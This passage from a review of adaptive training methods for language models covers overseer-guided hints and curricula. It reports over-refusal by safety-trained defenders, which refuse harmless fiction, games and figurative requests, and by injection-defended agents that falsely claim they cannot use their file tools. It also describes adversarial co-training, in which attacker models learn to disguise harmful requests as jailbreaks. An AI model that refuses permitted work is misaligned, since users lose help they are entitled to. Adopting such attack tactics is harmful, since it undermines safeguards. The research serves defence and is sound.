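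An overseer can also rewrite the question. In *Not All Prompts Are Equal*, Yue, Ma and colleagues (2026) look for image-based problems on which all the student's attempts earn the same reward. A stronger model reads those attempts and the correct answer, then adds guidance such as intermediate goals or a missing constraint. On a geometry test, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 65.4% with this method, compared with 60.6% with GRPO. The selection score is equally low when the student always fails and when it always succeeds, but the rewrites they describe all add guidance. Added guidance can't restore a training signal on problems the student already finds too easy.

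### An overseer that investigates

Zhang and colleagues' AutoScaffold gives the overseer more freedom than any of these systems. Its overseer, GPT-5.5, must diagnose the student's failures itself. The main test is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the student types commands such as "heat mug 1 with microwave 1". The overseer writes separate advice for each type of task.

Every ten steps, the overseer receives the student's success rates on reserved games, with and without the current advice. It can then make up to 15 requests for statistics, individual attempts, groups of attempts at the same task, or records of its own past decisions. At step 30 of one run, the student solved only 6.2% of the reserved heating tasks unaided. The overseer asked for four failed attempts and found that the student kept going to the coffee machine and the stove but never tried the microwave,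 the only appliance that heats anything in ALFWorld. In tasks that required a lamp, the student repeated an invalid command and never switched the lamp on. In tasks with two objects, it put the first one down and then picked it up again.

The overseer wrote new advice for all three task types and tested it on 30 reserved games of each type before using it in training. On heating tasks, the student succeeded 6.7% of the time without advice, 30% with the old advice and 40% with the new. On lamp tasks, the old and new advice both gave 30%. The overseer adopted the new advice for both heating and lamp tasks. The new advice for two-object tasks lowered success from 13.3% to 10%, so the overseer dropped it, although the difference was only one game in 30.

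By the next update, unaided success had risen to 16.7% on heating tasks and from 19.6% to 34.7% on lamp tasks. It also rose from 21.6% to 47.4% on cleaning tasks, where the advice hadn't changed, so the new advice can't explain all of the improvement. The overseer removed the heating and lamp advice within four updates, once it no longer helped.

AutoScaffold shows the shared advice in at most half of a task type's rollout groups so that the overseer can phase it out. In the remaining groups, the student practices without advice and the overseer measures its unaided success rate. The overseer should start withdrawing advice once that rate passes 50%. In one run, the overseer increased its help for 50 steps, then withdrew almost all of it by step 80. It later brought back help for the two-object tasks, which were still difficult, by giving short reminders about specific mistakes.

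The trained student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, completed 93.9% of tasks without help. The baseline, GiGPO, a relative of GRPO designed for tasks with many steps, scored 86.7%. Zhang and colleagues average their result equally over six task types. Averaging the baseline's six scores the same way gives 84.6%, so the choice of average doesn't explain the gain.

When the overseer used its proposals without testing them, the student reached only 79.8%, well below the baseline. Replacing the overseer's investigation with a fixed sample of failures gave 85.3%. To isolate the value of revising the advice, Zhang and colleagues copied the student at several points between steps 20 and 80 and trained each copy for 20 more steps with the revised advice, the old advice or none. The revised advice produced the best results every time.

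AutoScaffold also raised scores on question answering with a search tool from 42.1% to 46.1%, and on writing code for graphics processors by one to five points. The overseer was far more capable than its student in all these experiments, so they don't show how well the method would work for a student as strong as its overseer. Such a student might fail in ways the overseer can't diagnose.

### Taking over in the middle of an attempt

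The overseers described so far all act before an attempt begins, but in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, the teacher can interrupt while the student is writing. The method, MAESTRO, builds on a form of training called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

At the end of each paragraph, MAESTRO compares the tokens that the student and teacher models consider most likely. If the models disagree enough, the teacher writes the next part of the solution, and it writes more when the disagreement is greater. The teacher can step in at most twice. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, MAESTRO averaged 47.1% on eight mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 41.2%, and Relay-OPD, whose teacher writes a set number of paragraphs whenever it steps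 in, reached 45.2%.

MAESTRO intervenes less often as the student becomes more like the teacher, without needing a preset schedule. However, it doesn't check whether the student is right, so it could still take over an attempt when the student's approach is correct but unusual.

A separate experiment with a smaller student and very short attempts measured the effect of intervening too much. Accuracy peaked at 67.0% without intervention, 68.5% when the teacher wrote 15.6% of the text, and 64.5% when the teacher wrote 31.5%. The students that received the most intervention kept more of their peak accuracy as training continued, so the best amount of intervention depends partly on when training stops.

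### Whether adapting beats a simpler plan

The table compares each adaptive system with two baselines, one trained without that system's form of help and one trained with a simpler form of help. All scores are percentages on tests taken without help. The benchmarks differ between rows, so scores should only be compared within a row.

| System and student | Without this help | Simpler help | Adaptive help |
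|---|---|---|---|
| SEELE, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.2 | 31.7 (best fixed length) | 34.2 |
| ADHint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 57.6 (lengths on a timetable) | 58.6 |
| HiLL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.1 | 42.3 (SAGE) | 44.2 |
| MAESTRO, Qwen3-1.7B | 41.2 | 45.2 (Relay-OPD) | 47.1 |
| AutoScaffold on mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.7 | 70.0 (SAGE) | 70.1 |
| AutoScaffold on ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 86.7 | 78.6 (fixed set of skills) | 93.9 |

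Adaptive help came out ahead in every row, but on mathematics and image problems it beat simpler help by at most 2.5 points. AutoScaffold's investigations did barely better than SAGE's rule on mathematics. Its large advantage on ALFWorld is partly due to a weak baseline, because the fixed skills used for comparison came from another project and weren't written for this student.

AutoScaffold's advantage over QuestA is clearer in speed than in final score. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoScaffold reached 62.4% in 350 steps, while QuestA reached 61.1% in 1,100, but QuestA's own paper reports 63.3% for its final model.

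AutoScaffold did respond to individual problems, which a timetable can't do. At step 100, the student had failed every attempt at 575 of the 2,560 problems in the latest block. The overseer checked its earlier changes and found that after it lengthened short hints, the student had succeeded on more than half of those problems. It lengthened the short hints again and shortened the hints for problems the student was solving. At the next update, the student succeeded at least once on 86 of the 117 problems whose hints the overseer had doubled.

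### When help makes students worse

LUFFY, a method that several of these studies use as a baseline, replaces one of the student's attempts with a complete solution from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. In AutoScaffold's comparison on mathematics, a student trained with LUFFY scored 60.6%, 5.2 points lower than before training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the same student's score to 41.5%. This student had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so imitating another model may have displaced methods that worked better for it. LUFFY did improve another student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 37.8% to 41.7%, slightly more than GRPO did.

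Help can also weaken the student's performance without it. Suppose a rollout group contains four attempts without a hint, of which one succeeds, and four with a hint, which all succeed. The average reward is 0.625. GRPO gives each success a score of 0.77 and each failure −1.29, so it reinforces every attempt with the hint and discourages three of the four without it. Zhang, Tan and colleagues saw this effect in one training run, where rewards with hints kept rising while rewards without them collapsed.

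ADHint counters this by giving more weight to successes that were harder to achieve. In the example, the unaided success would score 1.94 instead of 0.77, the unaided failures would score −0.52, and the successes with the hint would score 0.48. Training doesn't always collapse without this correction. In a separate experiment, removing it reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance by only about a point.

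In Zhang, Tan and colleagues' main comparison, which used the same model, plain GRPO scored 56.5%, while four earlier methods that use hints or complete solutions scored between 25.6% and 51.8%. The solutions were about 3,100 tokens long, whereas earlier studies typically used a few hundred. Some training runs also crashed, and their scores come from the last checkpoint before the crash. The results therefore show that hint methods can be fragile in unfamiliar conditions, but they are a poor guide to how those methods perform in the conditions their designers tested.

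AutoScaffold's student also fell below the baseline when it always saw the shared advice, scoring 86.0% against 86.7%. A lack of unaided practice does not seem enough to explain this, because QuestA never removes its hints completely and its student still improved on unaided tests. AutoScaffold's mathematics prompts also still included an average of 26.7% of each solution at the end of training, while unaided accuracy on reserved problems rose from 28.8% at step 80 to 38.3% at step 160. The difference may arise because the household advice stays the same across a type of task, whereas the opening of a solution changes with every problem. A student can rely on familiar advice instead of learning the procedure, but it has to work out how to finish each new solution. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

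### What unaided accuracy leaves out

Nearly all of these overseers need a reference solution or an automatic checker, and often both. For example, SEELE can't show a model 60% of the solution to a request for advice about a family argument, because no reference solution exists. MAESTRO decides when to step in using only a teacher's probabilities, but its experiments also use mathematics problems with known answers. Zhang, Tan and colleagues list open-ended tasks as future work. AutoScaffold's graphics code comes closest to an exception because its reward is a graded score, but a program can still check whether the code works.

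Unaided tests also can't show whether a student has learned to defer to its guide, because they never include a user who insists on a wrong answer. In these experiments, the hints usually come from correct solutions, and AutoScaffold tests its written advice before using it. These precautions make the help more useful, but they also mean that the student almost always does better by following a hint.

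## Training experiments that attack the model

Unlike in the helping experiments, a second model, the attacker, now tries to make the student fail. The student, now called the defender, is a language model that should refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. The attacker rewrites requests so that the defender answers dangerous ones or refuses harmless ones. These requests have no answer key, so another language model usually judges the responses. The defenders are again small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

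### Who learns when, and for what reward

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe AdvGRPO, a co-training system built at Microsoft. It works as follows:

1. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, whose weights stay fixed. It receives a harmful request and learns to reword it so that GPT-4.1 answers.
2. Co-training starts with this practised attacker and an ordinary defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. From here on, the two take turns to learn.
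3. In the attacker's turn, the defender stays fixed for ten steps. The attacker earns more when the defender's answer is more harmful, more detailed and closer to the original request. It also earns a separate reward for writing coherent messages that keep the request's meaning.
4. In the defender's turn, the attacker stays fixed for ten steps. On harmful requests, the defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's score for the answer. On harmless requests, its reward is a score for helpfulness, so refusing everything doesn't pay.

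Both models learn through GRPO, which produces an unplanned curriculum. Suppose six of the attacker's eight rewrites use one disguise and two use another. Training reinforces the first disguise while it works. Once the defender learns to recognize it, those six attempts score close to zero. If one of the other two succeeds, its score is far above the group's average, and the attacker starts to use the second disguise more often. The defender then has something new to learn. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs, the attacker won easily at first, the defender caught up, and the rewards of both fluctuated until they settled after about 500 steps.

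The attacker's head start matters because an untrained attacker nearly always fails, which leaves the defender with groups of identical rewards. Attacks from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised requests, succeeded 32.1% of the time on average against defenders trained with an attacker that had no head start, compared with 21.8% for the full method. The three runs without the head start varied so much that the size of the effect is uncertain. Removing a model's safety training doesn't provide the same head start. The uncensored models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried as attackers beat GPT-4.1 at most 55% of the time, while their best trained attacker won at least 90% of the time.

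*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles at once. Half of the original requests are harmless. The attacker makes these look suspicious, and it wins if the defender refuses them. As in RARL, one side's gain is the other's loss, apart from small bonuses for format and for keeping the request's meaning.

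Liu and colleagues prove that the defender responds safely to every prompt if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes that a plain refusal earns a reward of zero, so the defender always has a safe option. They acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both of Self-RedTeam's main choices. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender, so their system, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models. They also argue that the attacker's reward shouldn't be the negative of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame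 instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker writes two versions of each request, the defender writes two answers to each version, and a judge picks the better of each pair. Paulus and colleagues use comparisons because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models, an attacker and a defender, which take turns as in AdvGRPO. The attacker first learns from written examples of 20 rewriting strategies. During the defender's turn, the attacker writes one attack per request and the defender answers it several times. During the attacker's turn, the attacker writes several attacks and the defender answers each once. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends this system with a reward for varied attacks and a store of old ones.

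The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed under each method. Both the harmful and harmless requests come from WildJailbreak; the harmful ones are disguised, and the harmless ones resemble attacks. All figures are percentages. The starting figures differ because the studies used different judges, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

| System | Attacks that succeeded before | Attacks that succeeded after | Harmless requests answered before | Harmless requests answered after |
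|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4 | 48.9 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| AdvGame | 69.6 | 8.5 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9 | 31.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9 | 21.2 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| MAGIC | 70.1 | 19.8 | 99.2 | 96.8 |
| DACE | 70.1 | 6.8 | 99.2 | 99.4 |

All of these systems except AdvGRPO also took their harmful training requests from WildJailbreak, in undisguised form, so the test is fairly close to the defenders' training. The defenders did worse against attacks of a different kind. When an automated attacker could spread its request over a conversation and try ten strategies, it succeeded on 94.9% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model, 85.4% against the MAGIC defender and 79.1% against the DACE defender.

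### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Training a defender on a fixed collection of attacks is simpler and faster than self-play. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a 14-billion-parameter model on which 74.2% of WildJailbreak's attacks initially succeeded. Training on fixed attacks lowered this to 51.4%. Self-play lowered it to 27.2% but took 44% to 48% longer. When they added practice on ordinary conversation to both methods, the gap narrowed, with 50.5% of attacks succeeding after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. The gap disappeared on an older set of attacks called DAN.

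Paulus and colleagues also found that training the attacker to attack better helped, but less than other parts of their design did. When they trained it only to follow the required format, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% for the full system. Replacing the judge's comparisons with separate scores raised the rate to 30.8%. Sampling text from the newest version of each model, instead of from a running average of recent versions, raised it to 49.5%.

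MAGIC's results point the other way. The full system had the highest final attack success rate, 19.8%, compared with 12.7% with a frozen attacker and 8.0% with an attacker that had no training. But the full system's defender was more useful. It answered 94.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. The defender trained against the frozen attacker answered 81.2%, and the one trained against the untrained attacker answered 88.8%.

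In MAGIC, the learning attacker made the defender more useful but not more resistant to attack. Wen and colleagues see this as a better balance. Usefulness may have improved because MAGIC's attacker, like Self-RedTeam's, disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones. As the attacker improves, the defender gets harder practice at telling the two apart, and blanket suspicion works less well. None of these comparisons isolates that effect.

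### When the attacks run out of variety

Training gives an attacker no incentive to find a second weakness while the first still works. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, the attacker's most common tactics kept becoming less effective, and it used none in more than 30% of its attacks. Co-training doesn't always prevent the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and they suspect that this is why their defender remained weak against DAN. They tried two published remedies that keep the attacker's word choice more random, but neither solved the problem, because an attacker can vary its wording indefinitely while using the same strategy.

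A narrow attacker also makes the defender look better than it is. Yu and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of MAGIC's training on four models that the attackers had not trained against. The attacker succeeded 43.9% of the time after 150 steps but only 14.3% of the time after 300, compared with 33.5% for a model with no attack training. An overseer that saw attacks failing late in such a run might conclude that the defender had become strong, when much of the change was in the attacker. It could check by testing the attacker on other models.

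To keep attacks varied, DACE sorts them into a 120-cell grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles of attack. The attacker must state which cell its attack belongs to. It then receives a bonus based on how much the attack evens out the spread of stored attacks across the grid, divided by the largest improvement any single attack could have made. An attack in the emptiest cell receives the full bonus if it works and half if it fails. The division keeps the bonus from fading during training, when each new attack has less effect on the spread because the collection is larger.

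In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%. Both still spread their attacks unevenly. On entropy, a measure of evenness, DACE scored 3.46 and MAGIC 3.38 out of a possible 4.79. DACE's attacker kept its strength, beating the four unfamiliar models 67.7% of the time after 300 steps.

The second danger is that a defender busy with new attacks forgets how to handle old ones. DACE therefore stores every successful attack and mixes some of them into later training. For each attack, it counts the times the attack has worked (s) and failed (f), and estimates the chance that it still works as

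(1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

A new attack has one success and no failures, so its estimated success rate is 67%. DACE reduces both counts by a tenth at the start of every round, because old results are less informative once the defender has changed. If the defender withstands the attack in the next round, the estimate falls to 49%. If it withstands the attack again a round later, the estimate falls to 38% and DACE deletes the attack, because the estimate is below 45% and rests on enough evidence. To choose which attacks to replay, DACE draws a random value from each attack's range of plausible estimates and takes the highest. An attack with little evidence behind it is therefore still replayed occasionally.

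This record is the closest thing in these systems to an overseer's notes on what the student can't yet do. When Yu and colleagues tested defenders from each stage against attackers from earlier stages, no old attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time. The defender had evidently kept its earlier defences, though this test alone can't show how much a defender without the store would have lost.

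### What defenders start refusing

Training against attacks can also make a model refuse safe prompts along with harmful ones. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, an earlier method called LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of which harmless requests this training affects. The attacker starts with no examples of attacks and must discover its own. The defender, the same Llama model, then trains on the attacks that worked. Across five families of attack that were not in its training, a score for how much usable harmful content the defender produced fell by 43%. It refused none of 100 ordinary instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

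| Type of safe prompt | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Discrimination questions that make no sense, about real groups | 44% |
| Discrimination questions about invented groups | 40% |
| Violent-sounding verbs with harmless targets | 28% |
| Figures of speech | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
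| Harmless settings such as games and stories | 8% |

Each type has only 25 prompts, but the pattern is clear. The defender still answers most factual questions but refuses most that involve fiction or figurative language. It learned to do this because the attacker had succeeded with fictional framings. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the trade-off is reasonable because most jailbreaks shared online involve some kind of pretence, but they concede that the defender responds to how a request is framed rather than to what the user wants. Novelists and people asking about games would therefore often be refused even when their requests are harmless.

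An overseer that checked for over-refusal only with ordinary instructions would have found nothing wrong with this defender. It would need to test harmless requests that resemble the current attacks. It would also need to check the quality of the answers, since the defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Two more rounds of attack and defence brought the reduction in harmful content to 76%. Markasserithodi and colleagues report over-refusal only for the first round, so it is unclear whether it kept growing.

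### Losing the ability to act

Refusals do more damage when a model works as an agent, because one refusal can stop a long task. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied models trained to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. This training used fixed sets of examples, with no attacker that learned. One method, StruQ, trains the model to separate instructions from data using special markers, and another, SecAlign, trains it to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions.

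Li and Zhao gave the models 97 tasks involving files, bank accounts, travel and messages. They first looked at each model's opening action, which it chooses before reading anything that could contain an attack.

| Model and defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
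| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

StruQ's failures were mostly malformed commands, while SecAlign's were refusals. For example, a model with working file tools was asked to find a quarterly report and replied that it couldn't access files. Agents had up to ten steps, so they could try again after a failure. Llama with StruQ usually recovered. Mistral with SecAlign almost never did, even though its first action was good more than twice as often as Llama's with StruQ. The first action therefore doesn't reliably predict how many tasks an agent will finish.

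The damaged models also refused fewer attacks written to avoid obvious warning signs. Of 289 such attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7%, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. The StruQ version also refused 70.5% of harmless technical texts that contained words such as "bypass" or "override", while the undefended model refused none of them. Li and Zhao conclude that the models had learned to spot typical features of the training attacks instead of recognising threats. They present the problem as fundamental to current defence training, but Meta SecAlign, a version trained by Meta, kept nearly all of its competence. It still refused fewer of the attacks than undefended Llama-3.1-8B, 68.0% compared with 79.6%.

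### Why some defenders stay useful

Most of the co-training studies report little or no loss of usefulness. CHASE disagrees, partly because the systems train on different harmless requests. CHASE's reinforcement learning stage includes none, and every refusal earns at least 0.55 while every compliant answer earns 0. Harmless requests appear only in a later stage, where the defender copies written answers to everyday instructions. These answers teach the defender to keep answering everyday instructions, and it does, but they don't teach it to recognise a harmless question about a violent game.

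Half of the requests in Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and DACE start as harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. All three methods let the attacker make these requests look more harmful and penalise the defender for refusing them. AdvGRPO rewards helpful answers to similar requests without disguising them. When trained against the smaller attacker, its defender answered 95.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, the same share as before training. In another MAGIC experiment, which fits the same explanation, no requests were rewritten, and the defender answered 99.6% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless ones.

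The starting model also matters. After AdvGame training, Qwen still answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while Llama's rate fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge for each model, which may explain some of the difference. Self-RedTeam's Llama defender answered only 52.8% of these requests when it trained without private reasoning before each response, and 93.6% when it trained with it. Reasoning first doesn't always help, though, since requiring it in MAGIC made the defender refuse more.

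Some losses also don't show up in the tests that most of these studies emphasise. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed little for most of the co-trained defenders, though Paulus and colleagues measured a fall from 69.3% to 64.8% in a Llama model that they trained with Self-RedTeam. MAGIC's 14-billion-parameter defender also lost about four points on GPQA, a harder exam. The quality of open-ended answers often fell more. Self-RedTeam's 14-billion-parameter defender won 36.9% of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers before training and 21.0% after. Training on fixed attacks did almost as much damage, so the changing attacker wasn't the main cause. Liu and colleagues raised the co-trained defender's win rate to 38.1% by adding 30,000 of the original model's own answers to harmless prompts to the training data, but this gave up some of the safety gain. MAGIC kept its 7-billion-parameter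 defender's open-ended answers about as good as before without adding such data, but its 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 38.1% to 31.0% on a similar comparison.

None of the co-training studies tests whether the defender can still use tools. A changing attacker might prevent the shortcuts that Li and Zhao found, because any surface feature the defender relied on would soon stop working. It might also teach the defender to distrust tools, as CHASE's defender learned to distrust fiction. Running Li and Zhao's tasks on a co-trained defender would show whether either happens.

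### Whether the pressure fits the defender

These attackers adapt to the defender, since they earn rewards only for weaknesses it currently has. But none of these systems has a rule that reduces the attacks when the defender starts refusing harmless requests, or stops them so that the defender can practise something else. AdvGRPO trains each side for ten steps at a time whether the defender is winning or losing, and switching sides after every step instead made little difference to most results.

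Only a few results show what happens when the attacker's strength varies. In AdvGRPO, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one made the defender harder to attack and also more likely to refuse harmless requests, as the first table shows. In MAGIC, the weakest attacker produced the defender that was hardest to attack, and that defender answered fewer harmless requests than the one from the full system. The two studies' results conflict on how a stronger attacker affects both measures. The attackers differed in more than strength, so it is difficult to say why.

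Work on image classifiers offers a more direct precedent. In 2020, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues proposed friendly adversarial training, which searches for a distortion that makes the classifier get an image wrong and stops soon after finding one, rather than continuing to the most damaging distortion. A weak classifier therefore trains on mild distortions, and the distortions grow as it becomes harder to fool. None of the language-model systems above limits its attacker in this way.

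The simulated robots in Reddi and colleagues' experiments did best when their adversary started out incompetent, while AdvGRPO's defender did better against an attacker with a head start. This is probably because a defender can always refuse, whereas a robot facing too strong an opponent may have no good move.

A defender that never refuses during GRPO training doesn't learn to refuse, even if it is able to. This was a problem in CHASE, where the defender refused 48% of the attacks that had previously always worked after reinforcement learning. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled more answers to every attack, kept the best refusal, and trained the defender to copy it. If no sample contained a refusal, another model wrote one. This help responds to failure, much like SAGE's hints for problems that a student never solves, but CHASE provides it at a fixed point in each round, after reinforcement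 learning, and as a complete answer to copy.

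## Experiments that both ease and harden training

A few systems can make training easier or harder depending on how the student is doing. Nearly all of them teach mathematics, coding or games, so they challenge the student with harder tasks rather than attacks.

### One round of a two-way curriculum

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Curriculum Generation*, come closest to an overseer that switches between help and challenge. They start with 200 mathematics problems and rate each one from 1, for beginners, to 10, for the hardest Olympiad problems. The student is Qwen3-8B-Base, and a DeepSeek model writes the new problems. With x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0 as an example, a round might go like this:

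1. The student attempts every problem in a test pool. It passes only if its reasoning and its final answer are both correct.
2. If the student fails the equation, the system writes an easier problem, such as t² − 3t + 1 = 0. It also writes a reversed one, such as finding k when (1 + √5)/2 is a solution of x⁴ − kx² + 1 = 0.
3. If the student solves the equation, the system writes a harder problem, such as finding every k for which x⁴ − kx² + 1 = 0 has four real solutions. It also moves the same idea into another branch of mathematics.
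4. A verifier checks the new problems and discards any with faulty solutions.
5. The easier and reversed problems go into the training set. The problems written after a success go into the test pool for the next round.
6. A failed problem stays in the pool. After more than three failures, it moves to the training set with its solution, for the student to memorize.
7. The student trains by copying the solutions in the training set.

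The harder problems therefore serve as tests. If the student solves one, the system writes a harder one. If it fails, it trains on easier or reversed versions, and it trains on the problem itself only after the fourth failure. Hu and colleagues ran four rounds after the initial training on the 200 problems, so with one diagnosis per round, a problem qualified for memorization only if the student failed it in every round.

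By the end, the student had trained on 5,873 examples and averaged 60.03% on six benchmarks, up from 44.50% before training. Fast-Math, the best of the seven datasets in the comparison, produced an average of 55.76% with about 7,900 examples, and MegaScience produced 52.50% with 1.25 million. More than half of the lead over Fast-Math comes from AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 questions. The datasets also differ in who wrote their solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of switching.

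Hu and colleagues split the finished training set by difficulty, but they never disable simplifying or hardening to see what each contributes. On four benchmarks, training on the 4,663 easier examples gave an average of 53.02%, the 1,210 harder ones 53.37%, and the full set 56.13%. The full set's lead may partly reflect its larger size, and its lead over the easier subset comes entirely from four more correct answers on AIME. A problem's difficulty is also an unreliable sign of whether it was simplified or hardened, because a simplified Olympiad problem can still be hard. Removing the reversed problems lowered the average to 51.35%, but it also removed 41% of the examples. A cleaner test would compare training sets of equal size from systems that only simplify, only harden, or do both.

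The theoretical case is no stronger. Hu and colleagues' proof that students learn fastest when difficulty matches ability assumes a formula in which the learning signal is already largest at that point.

### What other systems watch and change

*RLAnything* (2026) describes a rule that makes tasks harder or easier based on the student's pass rate. When the pass rate on a task leaves a set range, a language model rewrites the task using a summary of the student's errors. The system then measures the pass rate on the new version. It accepts a harder version only if the rate drops but stays above the lower limit, and an easier version only if the rate rises but stays below the upper limit.

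Most other adaptive systems change difficulty in only one direction. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements to prompts that have become too easy. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) raises the difficulty of automatically generated puzzles. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) starts with simplified versions of problems the student can't solve, then restores the difficulty in stages. Two further systems train the teacher as well as the student. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (HAP, 2025) rewards the teacher when the student fails, while SOAR, introduced in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), rewards the teacher when the student improves.

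| System | What it observes | What it can change | What rewards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional Curriculum Generation | Pass or fail on each problem | Writes easier, reversed, harder or varied problems | Nothing; it follows a rule |
| RLAnything | Pass rate on each task, and typical errors | Rewrites the task in either direction | Nothing, but each rewrite must pass a check |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | Two responses to the same prompt | Adds a requirement | Nothing; the tutor doesn't learn |
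| RLVE | Pass rate at the highest open level | Opens the next level | Nothing; it follows a rule |
| Cog-DRIFT | Pass rate on each problem | Moves the problem to a harder format | Nothing; it follows a rule |
| HAP | The student's return on each task | How often each task comes up | The student's failure |
| SOAR | Accuracy on hard problems before and after practice | Writes practice problems | The student's improvement |

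LLM-as-a-Tutor works without an answer key. A language model grades each response against a list of criteria and also compares two of the student's responses to a prompt. If they are equally good and neither has a real weakness, the model adds a requirement. One prompt was for a friendly email telling an employee that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. Every response scored 100, so the tutor added a requirement to name the policy. The average score on the original criteria fell to 92.5, and the responses began to differ in quality. However, the prompt never gives the policy's name, and the response that Kim and colleagues present as meeting the new requirement just inserts the placeholder "Company Policy Name".

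A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 51.96% on instruction-following tests with this method and 50.51% with unchanged prompts. On a slightly different average, adding requirements to every prompt gave 42.13%, and adding them to a random 28% gave 42.82%. Letting the tutor choose which prompts to add them to gave 43.19%, only 0.37 points more than random selection.

RLVE has 400 programs that generate problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. Each program starts at level 0 and opens the next level once the student has made a minimum number of attempts at the current top level and got 90% right. When Zeng and colleagues trained students on 256 of these programs at once, the programs' top levels after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12. This adaptive training consistently beat drawing levels at random from 0 to 20, although much of that range was too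 hard for the students. RLVE never gives hints, so it could not make a program easier than level 0.

A student that had stopped improving on its old training data gained 3.37 points on six reasoning benchmarks when trained with all 400 programs. It gained only 0.49 points from training on the old data with more than three times as much computing. The two runs used different tasks as well as different ways of setting difficulty, so this comparison can't isolate how much adapting contributed.

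Cog-DRIFT uses problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved in 64 attempts. Each problem starts with four answer options, then has ten, then shows the answer with some digits missing, and finally returns to its original form. It moves to the next format when at least half of the student's attempts pass. Qwen went from 0% to 10.11% on these problems in their original form, compared with 6.37% after ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 8.64%, compared with 0%. Training on an equal mix of the formats stopped producing gains partway through, while the staged version kept improving.

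Guessing can distort Cog-DRIFT's rule for moving problems up. A student that picks one of four options at random has about an 11% chance of getting at least half of eight attempts right. Because problems never move back down, about 45% of the problems the student can only guess at would have moved up after five checks.

### Rewarding the teacher

A teacher that earns rewards only from failure would keep choosing the task with the lowest return. HAP prevents this with a bonus for spreading its choices, weighted by a number λ, and a minimum probability for every task. Without the minimum, the teacher's best strategy is to choose each task with a probability proportional to

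e^(−return / λ).

If λ is 0.5 and the student's returns on two tasks are 0.9 and 0.1, the teacher chooses the harder one 83% of the time. As the student improves on that task, the teacher chooses it less often. The minimum probability ensures that the teacher still sometimes chooses mastered tasks, so that the student doesn't forget them. The teacher would still choose an impossible task most often, because the student's return on it never rises.

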